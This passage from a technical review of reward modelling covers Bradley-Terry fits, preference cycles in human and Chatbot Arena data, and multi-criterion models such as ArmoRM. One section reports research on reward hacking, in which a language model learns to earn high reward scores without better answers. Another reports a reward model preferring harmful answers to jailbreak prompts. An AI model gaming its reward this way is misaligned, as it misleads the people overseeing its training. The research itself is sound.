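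With equal sampling, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The fit puts B first and predicts that people choose A over B only 47% of the time. This happens because the fit has to place B far above C to reproduce B's lopsided win over C, while A's modest lead over C keeps A's score below B's.

Xing attributes the uneven log odds to limited attention: people easily notice what is wrong with C when it stands next to B, but tend to miss it next to A. Choices alone can't distinguish this from other explanations, and criterion switching is one of them. The following three criteria, applied without any noise, lead to the same percentages:

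| Share of comparisons | Ranking under the criterion |
|---|---|
| 48% | A, B, C |
| 12% | A, C, B |
| 40% | B, C, A |

A is the best answer under the criteria that decide 60% of comparisons, and the fit still ranks B first.

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia found a similar case earlier, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*. In their dataset, A beats B and C by 3 to 2 each, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The fitted scores are 0.32 for B, 0 for A and −1.26 for C, so B ranks first. If B had beaten C fewer than four times and everything else were the same, A would have had the highest score.

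They also estimated how common such reversals are. They randomly generated win rates for three options whose majorities gave a consistent order, and the Bradley-Terry ranking contradicted that order 16.6% of the time. This figure assumes that every combination of win rates between 50% and 100% is equally likely. Win rates for real answers are probably more regular, so the 16.6% is better evidence that reversals don't require a very unusual dataset than it is an estimate of their frequency.

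### Ranking by average win rate

At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero, which means that each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins. If all pairs are equally common, an answer with a higher fitted score has a higher predicted win rate, and therefore a higher actual win rate. The fit therefore ranks answers by their average probability of beating the others.

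Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. In Xing's example, A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 64%, so B comes first. For the 60/40 annotator with equal sampling, the average win rates are 51.3% for A, 50.0% for B and 48.7% for C.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that reward models follow this rule when something the model can't observe influences the choices. They call it hidden context. It can be the annotator's identity, the criterion that decided the comparison, or plain noise. Their theorem has several conditions:

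- Annotators compare uniformly random pairs of answers.
- The amount of data is unlimited.
- The model can give any answer any score.
- The loss includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique best fit.

Real reward models don't meet these conditions exactly, but the one about random pairs can be relaxed. The derivation still works if both answers in each comparison are independent samples from the same language model, with frequent answers counting for more. The fit then ranks answers by their chance of beating a random sample from that language model.

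The condition on scores matters more. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward function linear in fixed features can't implement the Borda count. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to a reward model when developers train only the final layer, and a better guide when they train the entire network.

An option's average win rate depends on which other options it is compared with. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with five people and three colors, which works just as well with criteria in place of people. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. If red and blue are the only options, blue wins by 3 to 2. With green included, red wins 7 of its 10 head-to-head votes, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Adding green therefore moves red ahead of blue, even though everyone ranks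 green below red.

Near-copies of an answer can have the same effect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it as a known weakness of Bradley-Terry reward learning that adding variants of one answer can change the scores of others, even though the variants provide little new information. A language model that produces many versions of the same mediocre answer therefore raises the scores of whatever beats that answer.

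The Borda count also ignores most of the information about how good an answer is on each criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the better answer always wins under whichever criterion applies, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile across the criteria. An answer that is slightly less safe than its alternatives gets the same safety percentile as a dangerous answer in a different set if both rank last on safety in their sets. A weighted sum of ratings would penalize the dangerous answer much more.

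Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking agrees with the average of the ratings if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently. Criterion switching usually violates this condition, because the rating of a helpful but unsafe answer changes far more between criteria than the rating of an answer that is average on both.

They tested a case of switching on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on the combined data, which doesn't tell the model which criterion applied. Then they tried the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

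| Training data | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful answer for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count, under which an answer can be helpful enough to make up for being harmful. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because almost any way of averaging the two criteria, including an ordinary weighted sum, would give results between those of the two specialized models.

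### Majorities of one

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that RLHF works as well as it does, even though reward models can override majorities, because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. If annotators compare every pair of answers to a prompt and each pair gets exactly one label, every recorded win rate is 0% or 100%. All margins are then the same size, so the unequal margins that misled the fit in Xing's example can't occur.

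In this setting an answer's Borda count depends only on how many other answers it beat. Xiao and colleagues prove that an answer that beat all the others gets the highest score, and that if the labels form a consistent ranking, the fit reproduces it. They also allow the labels to form a cycle, in which case three answers that each won once get equal scores. Noothigattu and colleagues show that an answer with no losses has no finite best score, so developers must penalize large scores or stop training early.

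This defence of standard training is weaker than it sounds. The fit reproduces the labels accurately, but the labels are unreliable because each "majority" is a single vote. In Xing's example, A beats both rivals in the population, but with one independent label per pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time, and B wins both of its own 35% of the time.

The proof also assumes that every answer has its own score, but a neural network learns from many prompts at once and gives similar answers similar scores. If the training data contains a thousand pairs that resemble A and B, and annotators chose the answer like A in 600 of them, the effect is similar to a 60% win rate for A over B, and the scores follow the Borda count again. Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior of standard training "largely incidental" and warn that it may disappear if developers collect several labels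 per comparison.

For that situation, they propose replacing the labels on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice. The fit then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote (the Copeland rule). In Xing's example, A beats two rivals, B one and C none, so the ranking is correct. For the 60/40 annotator, each answer beats one rival, so the result is a three-way tie, which arguably describes a cycle better than either of the rankings the standard fit produced.

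When disagreement comes from criterion switching, using majority labels can discard the less-used criterion. Suppose that helpfulness decides 60% of comparisons and safety 40%, with no noise. Whenever the two criteria conflict, the majority label follows helpfulness. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to rank answers by helpfulness alone, while the standard fit would give safety some weight.

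## How often real comparisons violate the single-score assumption

Most of the failures described so far come from constructed examples. How much they matter depends on how people actually choose, and the relevant studies measure three different things:

- whether people change the criterion they judge by
- whether their choice probabilities rule out a single score
- whether their majority choices form a cycle

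A majority cycle always rules out a single score. A single score can still work when people change criteria from prompt to prompt. People's choices can also be incompatible with any single score while still giving a consistent ranking. There is good evidence that criteria change, but much less evidence of majority cycles.

### Tversky's gambles and applicants

Tversky looked for cycles where his threshold rule predicts them. In his first experiment, people chose between gambles that each offered one prize:

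| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize in dollars but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles therefore looked about equally likely to win, and he expected some people to choose between them by prize. The difference in the chance of winning between a and e was much easier to see, so the same people might prefer e to a.

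Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who already chose roughly in this way. Over five weekly sessions they compared every pair 20 times, mixed in with other gambles that made earlier choices harder to remember. Six of the eight had majority cycles, all in the predicted direction. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also e over a 85%. One participant explained that he went by payoff when two gambles were close and by probability when they were far apart, and he doubted that this could make his preferences intransitive.

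In the second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between hypothetical college applicants, whose profiles gave percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky kept the 15 whose early choices fitted the threshold rule and designed new profiles around their estimated thresholds. In the final session, 30.7% of triples were intransitive. The best-fitting model without majority cycles predicted 19.9%, and the threshold rule predicted 30.2%. None of the participants had noticed that their choices were intransitive, and one, on seeing the record, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere." The instructions may have contributed, because they came close to describing the threshold rule. Participants were told that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable.

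Neither experiment measures how common cycles are, because he selected both the participants and the options to find out whether reliable cycles could occur at all. The choice of options alone makes a large difference. When he gave the preliminary test to 36 other students, 13 showed the intransitive pattern with the gambles above, but only 6 did when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning.

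### The dispute over individual cycles

The original analysis found statistically significant majority cycles in five of the eight participants. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that the analysis used the wrong reference distribution. With the right one, only one participant's cycles remained significant.

*Transitivity of preferences* adds the more basic objection that a mixture of rankings can produce a majority cycle. Under such a mixture, the five probabilities in the first participant's loop can sum to at most 4 (the limit for a loop of three is 2). They sum to 4.10, but with 20 choices per pair, chance could easily produce that excess. Across all such constraints, the reanalysis found a clear violation for one of the eight participants and a borderline one for another.

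The same researchers repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, using the original gambles at 2007 prices and two new sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, only two were significantly inconsistent with a mixture of rankings, and both came from the same student. This supports economists' assumption that people have transitive preferences at any given moment, but it gives less support to single-score reward models, because people who switch between criteria can also produce a mixture of rankings.

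*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes that choices can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity without fitting a mixture of rankings, and can fit a mixture while violating weak stochastic transitivity. The three annotators in the Condorcet example fit a mixture, but their majority cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% has no majority cycle, but no mixture of rankings fits these choices. The probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 2.1, and a mixture allows at most 2.

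Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reanalyzed the gamble experiment and six replications with a simple formula. If d is the number of steps between two gambles in the table, then

log odds of choosing the larger prize = a₀ + a₁d

A majority cycle appears if the log odds change sign between one step and four steps. A model with such a cycle fit the data of about a third of the participants. A transitive model also fit well for about a third of that group, so there is clear evidence of intransitivity for roughly a fifth of all participants.

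The formula also shows that preferences without a cycle may still not fit a Bradley-Terry score. Around a loop of three neighbouring gambles, the a₁ terms cancel and the cycle sum is a₀, so a Bradley-Terry score fits only if a₀ is zero. In the studies with complete data, about a quarter of participants chose the larger prize at a roughly constant rate, however far apart the gambles were. Ranyard and colleagues correctly count them as transitive, but a constant rate of 80% gives a cycle sum of 1.39, far more than the 0.55 of the annotator who switched criteria 60/40. Many of these participants chose so consistently, however, that their log odds are too extreme to estimate.

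Response times offer another way to separate preferences from noise. People usually choose faster when one option is clearly better, so mistakes tend to be slow. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, conclude that a person prefers x to y only if, for every time limit, x wins at least as many of the choices made within that limit as y does. Two participants show what this adds:

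| | First choice in the loop | Second | Third | Do response times confirm the cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 26 | 55% | 80% | 60% | No |
| Participant 27 | 65% | 90% | 60% | Yes |

In two existing experiments, 60 and 30 participants compared the same gambles many times. Among loops in which the method could determine every preference, an average of 19% were intransitive in the first experiment and 14% in the second. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because the rates did not differ between the first and second halves of the sessions.

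These cycles probably arise because the pair of options affects how people compare them, not because people switch criteria by chance. The method detects which option has the higher average score, and averages can't cycle. The 60/40 annotator's average score is higher for A than for C, so response times would never confirm the majority for C over A, provided that score gaps of the same size lead to the same response speed under both criteria. The most common cycles also fit this explanation, since participants accepted a series of small trade-offs but rejected the combined trade-off.

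Other estimates are much lower. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum had 220 participants judge each problem four times, used the repetitions to estimate their error rates, and found about 3% violations of transitivity. His earlier *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) challenged the mixture analysis, mainly its assumption that people draw a new ranking for every choice. The estimates measure different things and come from different gambles, many designed to provoke cycles, so none can be used to predict how often comparisons of AI answers will violate transitivity.

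### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for inconsistency in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 older language models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. After removing ties (31% of the votes) and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 connected models.

The cyclic part of the log odds made up 4.2% of their weighted sum of squares. With a limited number of votes, chance alone would produce some cyclic part, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which a Bradley-Terry model was exactly right. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these datasets and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. If the model were right, a share of 4.2% or more would occur about 0.8% of the time.

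The inconsistency in the Arena votes is therefore probably real, but it is small enough that a single ranking describes them well. The best single score loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. The cyclic part makes up 4.2% of the total, compared with 93% for the 60/40 annotator.

The result also depends on how the analysis treats ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides raises the p-value from 0.008 to 0.06, so the excess is no longer significant at the 5% level. It weakens further if pairs with fewer votes are included. If ties are excluded, the excess remains significant with a minimum of 50 or 200 votes per pair.

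The votes don't establish any majority cycle. The most inconsistent group of three language models was about three standard errors from a cycle sum of zero, which would not be unusual by chance among so many groups. The analysis also compares language models rather than individual answers. Each win rate pools many prompts and voters, so it can't show whether one person's judgments of answers to one prompt fit a single score.

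### Do annotators change criteria?

Developers sometimes have annotators judge by different criteria, as in HH-RLHF's separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. It is harder to tell whether annotators also switch criteria when the instructions stay the same.

Missing context is one possible reason that comparisons violate the single-score assumption. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, give the example "Is coffee good for you?", where a good answer depends on whether the user has high blood pressure. They started with 3,580 queries from five datasets, and three language models all classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. The researchers then generated follow-up questions and answers to supply that context.

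They collected 2,700 human ratings, covering 100 queries, three pairs of language models and three experimental settings. In two of the settings the answers were the same, but only one group of raters saw the context. The table gives the percentage of queries that each language model won, with ties making up the rest:

| Language models | People, no context | People, with context | AI judges, no context | AI judges, with context |
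|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o vs Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40.2–48.8 | 40.9–50.5 | 39.1–53.0 | 53.7–46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet vs Llama 3.1 405B | 58.8–37.5 | 45.9–36.5 | 47.4–47.1 | 44.9–54.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B vs Jamba 1.5 Large | 38.8–54.1 | 36.7–50.0 | 55.2–39.2 | 46.7–52.9 |

Context changed the AI judges' overall winner in all three pairs, although Claude's initial lead was negligible. The human raters' winners stayed the same, and the main change was that Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 21 points to 9 as ties became more common.

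Raters also explained their choices in writing. With context, they cited surface qualities such as style, tone and length about 5 to 7 percentage points less often, and cited content such as relevance and correctness more often. The procedure may account for part of this shift, because raters who saw the context first had to check each answer against it. Each rater saw only one query in one setting, so the study can't show that any individual changed criteria or reversed a choice.

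The reasons annotators write for *HelpSteer3-Preference* are also hard to interpret. An annotator who cites correctness for one pair and clarity for the next may have switched criteria, or may have fixed weights and mention clarity only because the two answers in the second pair are equally correct. To detect switching, researchers would need to know how the answers differ on every criterion, including those the annotator didn't mention.

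Even a real effect of context threatens a single score only if the prompt leaves out the context that annotators have in mind.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Pooling votes from different prompts can create a cycle even if a single score fits every prompt perfectly. The 60/40 example would have the same pooled percentages, including the majority cycle, if its criteria were types of prompt with the same scores, and 60% of votes concerned coding and 40% poetry. A reward model that takes the prompt as input could still fit all the choices exactly. The excess in the Arena votes could come entirely from this kind of pooling.

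Pooling different people's choices can also produce a cycle. In the snack data that Si analyzed, majority preferences among fruit snacks, M&M's and Reese's formed one. A population with three different rankings can explain this cycle if each person picks the snack they rank higher in 87% of comparisons.

Comparisons can violate the single-score assumption even when annotators agree. In a visual experiment that Xing reanalyzed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. One extra unit of difference between the bars raised the log odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and 2.70 for the most sensitive. Suppose two annotators with these sensitivities each follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, and agree that A is one unit better than B and B is one unit better than C. Together they choose A over B and B over C 77.4% of the time, and A over C 85.3%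 of the time, which gives a cycle sum of 0.70.

These pooled choices still fit one score per answer if the curve relating score differences to choice probabilities isn't logistic. A nonzero cycle sum therefore rules out the Bradley-Terry model but not every single-score model. Xing goes too far in concluding that the Arena votes rule out every single-score model, because that would require a violation of strong stochastic transitivity.

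Xing's own explanation is limited attention, which enters the model as a multiplier:

log odds = attention to the pair × true difference in value

Unequal attention can produce a nonzero cycle sum even if everyone applies the same criteria. But attention can't be negative in this formula, so the majority always favors the better answer, which rules out majority cycles. A majority cycle from one person on one prompt would therefore need another cause, such as criterion switching or a bias that differs between pairs. Xing allows for such biases and proves that, with them, the model can fit any choice probabilities, whatever the true values are.

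### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing one condition at a time:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Pooled prompts | Cycle sums disappear when each loop uses a single prompt |
| Pooled annotators | Cycle sums disappear within each person's choices |
| Limited attention | Cycle sums shrink when annotators get more time or help with checking |
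| Criterion chosen by chance | Cycle sums persist for one person and prompt, but disappear when the instructions name a single criterion |
| Criterion determined by the pair | One person's majorities cycle so reliably that the three probabilities sum to more than 2 |

Most of these tests need one person to compare all three pairs in a closed triple, ideally many times. The gamble experiments used 20 repetitions per pair, which is too few to detect a mild inconsistency. When choices are close to even, the standard error of the cycle sum with 20 repetitions is almost 0.8, larger than the 60/40 annotator's cycle sum of 0.55. About 160 repetitions per pair would reduce the standard error to half that cycle sum.

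Finding no cycle in a small sample is also not evidence that none exists. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the usual test by assuming that weak transitivity fails until the data show otherwise. To confirm a consistent order at the 5% level, the test needs about 106 comparisons per pair if the better answer in every pair wins 60% of the time, and about 26 if it wins 70%. Confirming the order would still not show that a single score fits, and Toyoda leaves a similar test of strong transitivity to future work.

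Comparing each pair in a triple of AI answers 106 times would take one annotator more than five hours, even if each comparison took only a minute. The annotator would also start to remember the answers, so the later choices would no longer be independent.

A cheaper design needs only one choice per pair. Some economists have counted how often people's choices form a predicted cycle and how often they form its reverse. *Transitivity of preferences* criticizes the use of such counts as evidence of intransitive preferences, but they work well as a test of the Bradley-Terry model. If the cycle sum is zero and the three choices are independent, the cycle and its reverse are equally likely. The 60/40 annotator would choose A over B, B over C and C over A in 16% of triples, and the reverse in 9%. About 200 similar triples would be enough to detect the difference, if the researchers predicted each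 cycle's direction from separate ratings of the answers.

The triples can come from different people and prompts, as long as one person judges all three pairs in a triple for the same prompt. Pooling them is harmless because, if every annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model on every prompt, the two directions of a preference cycle remain equally likely in the combined data. Unequal attention could still make one direction more likely, so some annotators would need extra time or help checking the answers.

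## Scoring each criterion separately and combining the scores

The most common multi-criterion reward model gives an answer one score per criterion and then combines these scores into a single number. A shared language model reads the prompt x and the answer y and turns them into a list of several thousand numbers, its internal representation f(x, y). Each criterion's score is a weighted sum of those numbers, with its own weights. The rule that combines the scores is usually another weighted sum, although some developers use a decision tree.

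Fixed weights are the simplest choice, but in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) consider them too rigid. Safety should matter a lot when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and little when the prompt is a request for help with a maths problem. Their model, ArmoRM, therefore sets the weights separately for each prompt.

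### ArmoRM's two training stages

Wang and colleagues started with a Bradley-Terry reward model of 8 billion parameters and replaced its single output with 19 new ones, for criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and code readability. They fitted these outputs to about 585,000 rated answers from eight datasets by minimising

loss = average of Σᵢ (predicted rating i − actual rating i)²

No answer had ratings on all 19 criteria, so the sum skips missing ratings. Every rating was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which gives the criteria the same range but not necessarily the same unit. The language model stayed unchanged, so this stage was an ordinary linear regression that ran on a CPU.

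The second stage trains the gate, a small neural network that reads only the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights gᵢ(x) that sum to 1. The final score is

R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) × r′ᵢ(x, y)

where r′ᵢ is output i after a correction for length. Most of the outputs tended to be higher for wordier answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each, choosing the multiple so that the remainder had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

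The gate learns from ordinary comparisons, about a million of them, through the Bradley-Terry loss

loss = −log σ(β × [R(chosen) − R(rejected)])

where σ is the logistic function and β is a learned number that sets the unit of the score. Nobody has to label which criterion matters for which prompt.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The Bradley-Terry model it was built from scored 83.6. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning and from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat questions, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. These results don't isolate the effect of the design, because ArmoRM also learned from the ratings and the comparisons used to train the gate.

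*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a study of training methods for reward models, includes a better-controlled comparison. A model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while one trained on all five criteria in the dataset scored 92.4. Training on more criteria doesn't always make a reward model better at picking the preferred answer.

### Why weights set by the prompt can't cause cycles

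The earlier example with medical questions and poems showed that an annotator whose weights depend only on the prompt still has one score per answer. The same is true of a reward model with any number of outputs. For a given prompt x, the weights are the same for every answer, so S(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) × rᵢ(x, y) is a single number that doesn't depend on which answer y is compared with. The model ranks A above B exactly when S(A) > S(B), so if it ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.

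The proof allows negative weights, and it covers ArmoRM because the length correction subtracts the same multiples for every answer.

The guarantee also means that such a model can't represent a preference cycle among answers to one prompt, however many outputs it has. For the annotator who switched criteria 60/40, ArmoRM could do no better than the closest single score. Once the prompt has fixed the weights, the 19 weighted sums of f(x, y) combine into a single weighted sum, so ArmoRM is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model whose last layer changes from prompt to prompt.

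A gate that reads both answers loses the guarantee. Suppose it gives correctness a weight of 0.8 if either answer contains code and 0.2 otherwise, with the remaining weight on style:

| Answer | Contains code | Correctness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 6 | 5 |
| B | No | 5 | 7 |
| C | No | 7 | 4 |

| Comparison | Weight on correctness | Weighted sums | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.8 | 5.8 and 5.4 | A |
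| B with C | 0.2 | 6.6 and 4.6 | B |
| C with A | 0.8 | 6.4 and 5.8 | C |

The result is a cycle. B scores 5.4 against A but 6.6 against C, so it has no single score. The gate could avoid this by looking at one answer at a time. If each answer's weights depended only on its own code, the scores would be 5.8 for A, 6.6 for B and 4.6 for C, which is a consistent ranking.

### Training on comparisons and ratings together

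Ratings on several criteria cost more to collect than comparisons, and a reward model trained on too few of them is weak. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, address this by training on both kinds of data at once. Their model has one output for overall preference and one for each criterion, all attached to the same language model. The loss is the sum of the two losses already described:

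loss = average of −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) + average of Σᵢ (predicted rating i − actual rating i)²

where s is the overall output. Unlike in ArmoRM's regression stage, training also adjusts the language model, so both datasets shape the shared representation. The comparisons and ratings can come from different prompts and answers. Afterwards, developers can use the overall output, the average of the criterion outputs, or the average of both.

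The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for a small language model, Gemma 2B, where guessing would score 50%:

| Training data | Overall output, comparisons only | Overall output, joint training | Criterion average, ratings only | Criterion average, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 comparisons and 240,000 answers rated by GPT-4 | 68.2% | 72.8% | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 answers rated by people | 64.2% | 71.0% | 55.8% | 65.4% |

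Joint training improved both kinds of output, but the criterion outputs gained more. With the larger Mistral 7B, the criterion average rose from 76.3% to 80.7% on the larger datasets and from 66.0% to 79.9% on the smaller ones. For Gemma, however, the overall output still scored well above the criterion average. One likely reason is that an equal average treats every criterion in the human ratings as a merit, including verbosity and complexity.

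The single-score baseline was not trained on the ratings, so it may have done worse partly because it had less information. The best competing method, which also trains the reward model to keep generating text, reached 71.5% and 69.5%. Joint training beat it by only 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also added a gate like ArmoRM's to an 8-billion-parameter version of their model. This version matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4% across RewardBench's four main categories, using 20,000 rated answers instead of 585,000. The two models start from different versions of Llama, so joint training may not be the only reason it needed less data.

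Zhang and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less convincing than their results. They prove that the average of the predicted criterion scores is at least c × s − ε, where s is the overall score and c and ε are constants. The proof assumes that answers people prefer also tend to have higher total ratings. They conclude that a high overall score ensures respectable quality on the individual criteria. But ε may be large, and the bound applies only to the average, so an answer can still have a very low safety score if its other scores are high enough.

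### Extracting directions from ordinary comparisons

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, avoid criterion ratings altogether. Their decomposed reward models use 550,000 ordinary comparisons. For each one, they compute the difference between the representations of the two answers:

z = f(x, chosen) − f(x, rejected)

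Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction wᵢ gives an answer one score, wᵢ · f(x, y). This step needs no further training of the language model. Luo and colleagues kept the top 100 directions.

To combine them, the method needs a few comparisons that reflect the user or criterion of interest. It calculates the Bradley-Terry loss Lᵢ of each direction on these examples and sets

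weight of direction i = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)

Directions that predict the examples well get more weight. Each user's weights are the same for every comparison, so the combined score can't produce cyclic preferences.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench, with 15 examples per category, and on RPR, a test set for personalised preferences, with five examples for each of five criteria, such as humour and scientific rigour. They also tried 100 random directions with the same weighting rule. The table shows the better of two kinds of random directions:

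| Reward model and test | Single output | Random directions | PCA directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, RPR | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama 8B, RPR | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Llama 8B, RewardBench | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

For Gemma, random directions achieved about 70% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from examples of the relevant criterion, which the single output didn't have. PCA mattered more for Llama.

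The directions PCA finds are ways in which answers differ, and the examples then show which of those differences matter to a particular person. Apart from a step that centres the data, PCA would find the same directions if every label were random. This is because swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z, which doesn't change how far the differences spread in any direction.

Some directions match recognisable criteria. One of Gemma's directions predicted the preferred answer in 96.4% of the humour comparisons, against 69.0% for the single output. Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 directions after seeing the test results, which inflates the figure, but the best of 100 outputs that guessed at random would have reached only about 65%. They did not check by hand what each direction represents.

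### What the separate scores add

Separate scores make it possible to see why a reward model preferred an answer. With weights set by the prompt, the gap between two answers splits exactly into one part per criterion:

S(A) − S(B) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) × [rᵢ(x, A) − rᵢ(x, B)]

If most of the gap came from length, a developer could see the bias and reduce that weight.

The weights are harder to interpret than they appear from the formula. The model's documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, includes an example prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest weight, 0.199, goes to code complexity, which has nothing to do with the request. Verbosity gets −0.109 and instruction following 0.079.

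Correlated outputs are a plausible explanation. If two outputs always rise and fall together by the same amount, moving weight from one to the other leaves every score unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine how much weight each should have. The gate learns whatever weights predict people's choices, and these may not reflect which criteria people care about.

A developer can also change the weights without retraining the reward model, for example by raising the weight on safety to make a chatbot for children more cautious. This works as intended only if the safety score measures safety alone. If an apologetic tone also raises the score, the higher weight will produce more apologies.

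Combining several scores may also make reward hacking harder. In reward hacking, a language model learns to get high scores without giving better answers, and raising several scores at once with a trick should be harder than raising one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using reward models to train a language model and to select the best of up to 405 answers. They judged the results with a larger "gold" reward model in place of people.

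In the test with Gemma and unfamiliar prompts, the gold score kept rising for the jointly trained model in both training and selection. Averaging the scores of separately trained models for overall preference and for the criteria helped in training, but did worse in selection than the ordinary single-score model because the separate criterion model was too weak.

The overall output of the jointly trained model performed about as well alone as when averaged with the criterion outputs. The protection therefore seems to come from how training on the ratings changes the shared representation, and developers may not need the criterion outputs when they use the model. Human judges would provide stronger evidence, since the gold model also gives a single score and may share the same weaknesses. With Mistral 7B, the ordinary reward model showed no clear hacking on unfamiliar prompts, so the benefit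 may depend on how weak the original model is.

### Does a "helpfulness" output measure helpfulness?

An output learns to predict the ratings in its training data, so its label can be no more accurate than those ratings. ArmoRM has two outputs labelled "helpfulness". One predicts ratings by about 200 people in the US, and the other predicts ratings by GPT-4, which followed different instructions. Wang and colleagues kept the two outputs separate for this reason.

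Language models are questionable raters because their judgment of one criterion often affects their rating of another. Li and Chaturvedi (2026) measured this in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* by comparing language models' ratings with human ones. They divided texts into those that were about equally good on every criterion and those that were much better or worse on the criterion being rated than on the others. A rater that judges each criterion independently should agree with people equally well on both groups.

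Every model tested agreed with people significantly less on the uneven texts for at least some criteria. For GPT-5.4 mini, the correlation with human ratings of news summaries differed between the groups by an average of 0.20. Telling the models to ignore the other criteria barely changed the average gap, which went from 0.183 to 0.186 for Llama 70B and from 0.164 to 0.161 for Qwen 32B. Deleting irrelevant remarks from the models' written reasoning before they gave a rating reduced the gap to 0.164 for Llama 70B and 0.139 for Qwen 32B.

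*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports the same tendency to give similar ratings on all criteria, even when an answer is clearly weaker on some, and finds that rating each criterion separately can reduce it. The experiments tested language models prompted to rate text, not reward models trained to output scores. But a reward model trained on such ratings will learn to reproduce their errors.

Two outputs can be highly correlated even when both are labelled correctly, because good answers are often good in several ways. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, the raw correlations between a language model's marks for different traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. After adjustment for each essay's overall quality, the average correlation was only 0.26, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49 across 12 models. The adjusted figure for trained human markers was between 0 and 0.07 on one set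 of essays and 0.26 on another, the same as the models' average.

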